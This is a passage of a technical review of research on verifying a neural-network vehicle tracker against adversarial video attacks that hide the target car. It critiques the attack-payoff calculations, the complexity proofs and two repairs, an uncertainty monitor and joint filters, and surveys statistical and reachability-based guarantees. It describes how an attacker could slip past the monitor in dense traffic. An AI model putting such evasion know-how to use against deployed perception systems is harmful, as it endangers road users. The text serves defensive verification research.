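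Where windows overlap, one change may help hide a car at two steps. The sum then counts that change twice, so the real attack is smaller than the calculated one. The sum can also be too low, because hiding the car at step 6 may require a pixel to be brighter while hiding it at step 7 requires the same pixel to be darker. The payoff for step 6 also allows changes to frames 3 to 6, but an attacker working on live video cannot go back and change frames 3 to 5 when step 6 arrives.

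Altered video would also continue to affect the system after the attack ends. A change in frame 8 stays in the network's inputs until step 11 and in the background picture until step 12 or 13, but the search assumes clean images from step 9. These difficulties disappear if the attacker can rewrite each network input separately. Sun and colleagues describe an attacker who intercepts the inputs to the perception unit, which could mean either the video or the windows cut from it.

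For attacks that fool the network, a cautious way to avoid the problem is to use the largest single payoff instead of the sum. Under Euclidean distance, a change to the whole video is at least as large as the part of it within any one window. The largest payoff, if proven, is therefore a lower bound on the total (ignoring the resampling when the software aligns frames), though it may be far below the sum.

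### Where the calculation departs from the definitions

The definition of robustness sums the combined payoffs over the attacked steps, but the printed algorithm also divides that sum by $u-l$, the difference between the last and first attacked steps. Every track in the same attack period has the same divisor, so track 11 is still the failing track with the lowest combined payoff. The division does change the comparison with $\theta$. For example, if 6.81 were an average with a divisor of 2, the total would be 13.62.

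Averaging can also reverse the ranking of attacks of different lengths. An attack that perturbs each of four frames by 3 has a total of 12 and an average of 3, while one that perturbs each of two frames by 5 has a total of 10 and an average of 5. The shorter attack is therefore smaller by total but larger by average. Huang and colleagues elsewhere describe the payoff as the total perturbation added to the images, so the experiments probably use the sum, and the division is probably a mistake.

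For resilience, it matters more that the experiments search the whole track for the largest deviation, not only the attacked steps. Track 11's deviation of 53.65 occurs at step 19, eleven steps after the attack ended. Applying the definition as written could only lower the optimum or leave it unchanged. The published figures omit track 11's deviation at steps 6 to 8, but its total allows a rough guess. If the deviation grew at a steady rate, it was between 22 and 35 pixels when it began. Track 5 recovered from 30.51. The apparent gap between deviations the tracker recovers from and those it doesn't may therefore arise only after the attack, once the filter is following the wrong car.

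### How hard the two problems are

Huang and colleagues claim that both verification problems are NP-complete. Solutions to such problems are quick to check, but no known algorithm finds them in polynomial time in every case. Strictly, it is the attacker's task of finding a failing track within a given budget that is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem. Marro and Lombardi make the same distinction for a single network and prove that even finding an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU units. The tracker's search takes the payoffs as given, so that difficulty lies in the attack tool's task.

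The proof for robustness uses the knapsack problem, in which a buyer chooses among items, each with a cost and a size, and wants the cheapest selection whose total size exceeds a demand $W$. Huang and colleagues turn each item into one step of a transition system, with one state for taking the item and another for skipping it. The item's cost becomes the attacker's payoff and its size becomes the deviation. Among tracks with a total deviation above $W$, the one with the lowest payoff then corresponds to the cheapest selection.

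Suppose three items have costs 2, 5 and 3 and sizes 4, 3 and 6, and the demand is 9. The best choice is the first and third items, which cost 5 and have a total size of 10. The printed construction cannot represent this choice, because its transitions leave only from states in which the buyer took the previous item, so the track cannot continue after the second item is skipped. Adding the same transitions from the "skipped" states fixes this.

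The costs also need a repair. In this model, the attacker incurs the cost of blocking the transitions that come before the chosen one. The construction places skipping an item before taking it but assigns the item's cost to the taking transition, so taking an item costs nothing. Moving the cost to the skipping transition fixes this, because the attacker then incurs it exactly when the track includes the item. With both repairs, the reduction works and the robustness claim holds.

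Huang and colleagues base the resilience claim on *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020). Daskalakis and colleagues study continuous functions of two variables, where one side chooses $x$ to make the function small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large, and prove that deciding whether a min-max point exists is NP-hard. The resilience problem also contains a minimum and a maximum, but only the attacker chooses anything. Once the attacker has picked a track, the maximum is the largest number in a short list. Huang and colleagues give no reduction from one problem to the other.

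On a finite graph whose states and transitions are all listed, the resilience problem can be solved in polynomial time. It is a bottleneck-path problem, which asks for a path whose largest deviation is as small as possible. An algorithm can pick a limit, delete every state whose deviation during the period in question exceeds it, and check whether the start still connects to a final state that has not recovered. The smallest limit that leaves such a connection is the optimum. In the 17-track example, a limit of 50 removes every failure, and tracks 1 and 11 reappear at 53.65. Each check takes time proportional to the size of the graph, and only the deviations that occur in the graph need to be tried as limits. The NP-completeness claim would therefore be true only if P equals NP.

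This helps little with the tracker, because different histories generally leave the filter with different estimates. Tracks therefore rarely merge, and listing the graph means building the whole exponentially large tree. Verifying resilience might still be hard when an algorithm is given only the filter and the detections and has to work out the states from them, but that would need a separate proof.

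## Repairing the tracker and extending verification to whole autonomous systems

Hiding the target can leave the tracker with no detection in light traffic, or cause it to use another car's detection in heavy traffic. Huang and colleagues propose a repair for each problem.

### An alarm for growing uncertainty

A runtime monitor watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when the system breaks a set condition. For the tracker, the condition is that the filter's uncertainty about the car's position must not rise. Huang and colleagues measure this uncertainty as $\tau$, the sum of the position variances in the covariance matrix, and the alarm sounds whenever

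$$\tau(\rho_k) > \tau(\rho_{k-1})$$

As long as detections keep arriving, $\tau$ only falls. With the published settings, and one frame as the unit of time, the variance in each direction starts at 900, drops to about 25 after the first detection and levels off near 17. A single missed detection then triples it to about 50, so the monitor can easily spot a miss. The miss also widens the gate from about 17 pixels to 25 in the next frame, and a second miss in a row widens it to 34.

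The monitor fails in dense traffic. If the attacker hides the target while another car is inside the gate, the filter accepts that car's detection, the filter's variance stays low and the monitor raises no alarm. An attacker who can predict the gate can choose a frame in which this will happen. Huang and colleagues accept that the monitor suits scenes with few surrounding vehicles.

An ordinary miss raises the uncertainty by exactly as much as an attack does. The detector looks for movement, so it may miss a car that stops at a traffic light. It may also miss one that passes under a bridge. Suppose the detector misses the tracked car in 5% of frames, independently, with no other car nearby. The alarm would sound at least once in 64% of 20-frame tracks. With a 1% miss rate, it would still sound in 18% of them. Waiting for two misses in a row would cut the 64% to under 5%, but it would also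 let an attacker cause one miss without setting off the alarm. Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for the monitor, and without one it's hard to say whether an operator would leave it switched on.

### Following the neighbours as well

The other repair, joint Kalman filters, gives each nearby vehicle its own filter. At each step the software calculates how likely each detection is under each filter's prediction and sorts the pairs from most to least likely. It then works down the list, still applying the gate, and matches each filter with at most one detection and each detection with at most one filter.

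Suppose the target's filter predicts a position of 100, a neighbour's filter predicts 111, and the combined variance of each is 41, as in the earlier one-dimensional example. The attacker hides the target, and the only remaining detection is at 112. A single filter tracking the target would accept it, since it is within 12.8 of the prediction. Joint filters assign it to the neighbour, because it is almost six times as likely under the neighbour's prediction. The target's filter then receives no detection and continues at its present velocity.

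The software also has to create and remove these extra filters. When a detection near the target isn't assigned to any filter, the software looks for another unassigned detection close to it in the previous frame. If it finds one, it starts a new filter and uses the displacement between the two detections as the velocity. It removes filters whose vehicles have moved far from the target.

The two repairs work best together because joint filters turn a silent switch to another car into a missing observation, which the monitor can detect.

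Joint filters do less well on curved paths because they assume constant velocity and so predict a straight line. A car doing 30 km/h around a bend with a radius of 20 metres covers 20 metres in three frames. If the attacker hides the car for those frames, the prediction ends up nearly 10 metres away from it, or about 20 pixels. Another car's detection may then fit the prediction better than the target's. Huang and colleagues report larger deviations in such cases when there are many detections, and attribute them to the constant-velocity model.

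A neighbour also does not protect the target until it has its own filter. An attacker could hide a neighbour first, so that no filter is tracking it, and then hide the target as the neighbour reappears. To cover this attack, each state of the transition system would have to include every filter's estimate and covariance, as well as the detections not assigned to any filter. Huang and colleagues define the system only for a single filter, and do not say whether their repeated search allowed attacks on the neighbours' filters.

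### The same scene after the redesign

Huang and colleagues applied both repairs and repeated the search on the scene with 17 possible tracks. Only the original track remained. They removed every track that lacked an observation at some step, because the monitor would detect it. The joint filters prevented the tracks that relied on another car's detection.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness optimum | 6.81 | infinite |
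| Robustness representative value | 3.10 | infinite |
| Resilience optimum | 53.65 | 53.65 |
| Resilience representative value | 30.51 | 30.51 |

The infinite optimum means that no attack in the model can mislead the tracker without setting off the alarm. An attacker who only wants to stop the tracker from locating the car can still hide the car and set off the alarm. The result also covers only missed detections, because the threat model is restricted to them.

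The unchanged resilience figures are odd. Huang and colleagues explain that once a filter has switched to another vehicle, it has lost the true target's history, and neither repair restores it. That explanation of the filter is sensible, but the figures cannot come from the second search. With no attacked tracks left, there is no minimum to take, so the resilience optimum should be infinite for the same reason the robustness optimum was. The 53.65 comes from tracks 1 and 11 of the first search, neither of which remains in the second.

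The figures could still apply if something else pushed the redesigned tracker 53.65 pixels off course. The tracker would probably fail to recover, but the second search did not test this. Huang and colleagues suggest that recovery will need extra information, such as the vehicle's appearance or a map of the roads.

All of this concerns one car in one scene, attacked in three frames. Huang and colleagues say the redesign improves robustness without making the tracking less precise, but give no figures for precision. They also found that joint filters are weaker on bends, so a search of a scene with a bend and heavy traffic might well find a successful attack.

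### What a statistical guarantee would say

Runtime monitors are also central to a position paper that Wei Huang and Xiaowei Huang wrote with four others. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for such systems. Neural networks fail too easily, and the world in which they operate is too varied to specify. They propose to pair each network with a monitor and to aim for a statistical guarantee:

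$$P(\text{err} \le \epsilon) > 1-\delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the monitored network's error rate in use, $\epsilon$ is the highest error rate the guarantee allows, and $\delta$ is an upper limit on the chance that the test data were misleading.

Hoeffding's inequality, one of the tools that Bensalem and colleagues mention, shows how much data this takes. For $n$ independent samples, the chance that the true error rate exceeds the observed rate by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence,

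$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 600$$

If a network makes 12 mistakes on 600 independent inputs, its observed error rate is 2%, and its true rate is below 7% with 95% confidence. Reducing the margin between the two rates from 5 percentage points to 1 takes about 15,000 inputs.

At the tracker's frame rate, 600 frames is only eight minutes of video, but consecutive frames are not independent. They show the same cars in the same light, and each network input shares three of its four frames with the next. A shadow that hides a car in one frame will probably hide it in the next. In an extreme case where results come in blocks of ten identical outcomes, 600 frames count as only 60 independent samples, and the margin grows from 5 percentage points to 16.

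Correlation matters even more at the tracker's next step, because the tracker is most vulnerable to several misses in a row. The same network error rate can therefore lead to very different risks for the system. If misses were independent and occurred at a rate of 5%, three given frames would all fail once in 8,000 times. If misses always came in long runs, all three could fail almost once in 20 times.

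The proposed monitor also differs from the tracker's in that it checks the network itself, before any filter is involved. Its designers record the network's internal features for known inputs, cluster them, and draw a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts a new decision if its features fall in a box of good past decisions, and rejects it if they fall in a box of bad ones. A monitor that rejected every decision would be safe but useless, so the design has to balance safety against performance.

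The guarantee would have two levels, one for how often decisions inside a box are wrong and one for how often new inputs fall inside the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work. One could add up the error rates and the chances $\delta$ that each bound is wrong, but this would require many more samples. With 100 boxes and a total $\delta$ of 5%, each box would need about 1,520 samples instead of 600, and none of them could be samples used to draw the boxes.

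Extending a guarantee from the network to the whole system is also still only planned. Bensalem and colleagues say that an average error rate for the network is enough if its failures are unrelated to those of other components, and that otherwise the analysis should work input by input. The tracker seems to need input-by-input analysis, because the harm from a missed detection depends on which other cars are nearby at that moment.

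The 2024 article lists a "formal guarantee" of robustness and resilience among its contributions, which is compatible with the 2023 argument by Bensalem and colleagues if the article is read narrowly. Its method takes one recorded scene, one original track, one attack period and a set of payoffs, and searches every track that the model allows. This gives a deterministic result about the model, to the extent that the payoffs are sound. Bensalem and colleagues consider a deterministic guarantee infeasible for inputs that nobody has recorded yet. But the article's statement that "the robustness and resilience of the LE-SES is guaranteed" suggests a result about the tracker in general, and the 2023 argument counts against that reading.

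The statistical form is also limited, because it averages over the inputs the system normally receives. An attacker chooses the inputs, so a low average error rate is weak evidence about the worst an attacker could do. Huang and colleagues also point to a later model by Bensalem, Xiaowei Huang and others (2024) that describes these systems with probabilistic transitions, but they note that it has not been tested experimentally.

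### Starting from a bound on the perception error

Other groups put a bound on the error in the perception system's output, instead of modelling attacks on the images, and work out what the rest of the system can do if the error stays within that bound.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2026) treats perception, estimation and control as one closed loop. It assumes that the estimate equals the true state plus a bounded error $e$, and lets an adversary choose $e$ at every moment. The method computes every starting state from which some sequence of errors could lead to a failure within a time limit. From any other state, the system stays safe up to that limit against all errors within the bound.

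In one case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second and steers using a neural network's estimates of its position and heading. It fails if it strays 10 metres from the centreline. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and proved the aircraft safe for 20 seconds under bounds that cover up to 99.68% of them. The proof does not cover the other 0.32%. If the system used ten images a second and the errors were independent, nearly half of all 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the bounds, although one such error would not necessarily cause a failure.

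Like Huang and colleagues, they also used the results for redesign. The original controller was unsafe at a coverage of 99.7%, but they found other settings that remained safe. In another case study, of a lunar rover, the method found many unsafe states that 10,000 random runs from each starting state on a grid missed, which supports using exhaustive analysis over sampling.

Lin and colleagues point out that one can always choose a bound large enough to contain every error. For the tracker, such a bound would be of little use, because one attack in the 17-track scene puts the estimate 937 pixels off, almost half a kilometre, and hardly any controller could be safe under an error that large. Huang and colleagues set out to determine whether the error stays small under attack. The two methods could therefore be used in sequence, with the tracker's search supplying the bound for the reachability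 analysis.

Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, use conformal prediction to get their bound on perception error from data. They run the system many times, note the largest perception error in each run, and sort these values from smallest to largest. With $N$ runs, the value in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ bounds the largest error in a new run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For 1,500 runs and 95% confidence, the bound is the 1,426th value.

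Treating each whole run as one sample solves the problem of consecutive frames, because errors within a run are allowed to be correlated. The method requires many independent runs, so one long video is not enough. The new run must also come from the same conditions as the old ones, so the method doesn't cover an attacker who appears only after deployment. Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulation to a deployed system to future work.

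Perception errors are often larger in some states than in others, so the researchers divide the possible states into regions and give each its own bound. A reachability tool then computes sets that contain the system's state at every step, again with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They tested this on a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from an image, while the controller received the true velocity. With seven regions, the largest reachable set was about half the size of that from an earlier method whose bounds vary with time (0.115 against 0.225), but the computation took five times as long. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to regions in several dimensions and to a small racing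 car that senses its surroundings with lasers.

Neither approach includes the filter's own uncertainty. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) adds it by using states that contain an estimate and a covariance, much like those in the tracker's transition system. An adversary chooses each difference between the observation and the prediction, within a multiple $\kappa$ of its standard deviation. The unsafe region grows with the uncertainty. In a simulated pursuit, this method cut collisions from 25–31% of runs to 0.1–2.5%, though the safety controller intervened in more than 90% of runs.

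With $\kappa = 3$ and a two-dimensional position, their theorem gives a probability of at least 98.9% that the system is safe at any one moment, but not for a whole run. Over 20 moments, the guarantee alone would allow a total risk of up to 22%. The theorem also assumes that the covariance describes the true error, and this assumption fails once the tracker has taken the wrong car's detection.

### Filters with learned parts

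The methods of Huang and colleagues and of Paudel and Borquez both require knowing the filter's equations, but some newer filters learn part of them. For example, KalmanNet (2021) keeps the prediction and correction steps but uses a recurrent neural network to compute the gain.

The tracker's search could still run such a filter once its training is over, because the same inputs would give the same track, but each state would have to include the recurrent network's memory. A bigger problem is that KalmanNet in its original form does not compute a covariance, so the tracker would need another measure of uncertainty to set its gate, and the runtime monitor would have no $\tau$ to check. If the filter went on learning in use, a result from before deployment would describe only an earlier version of it. Methods that only bound the error of the final estimate avoid these problems because they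 do not depend on the filter's internals, but someone still has to show that the bound holds under attack.
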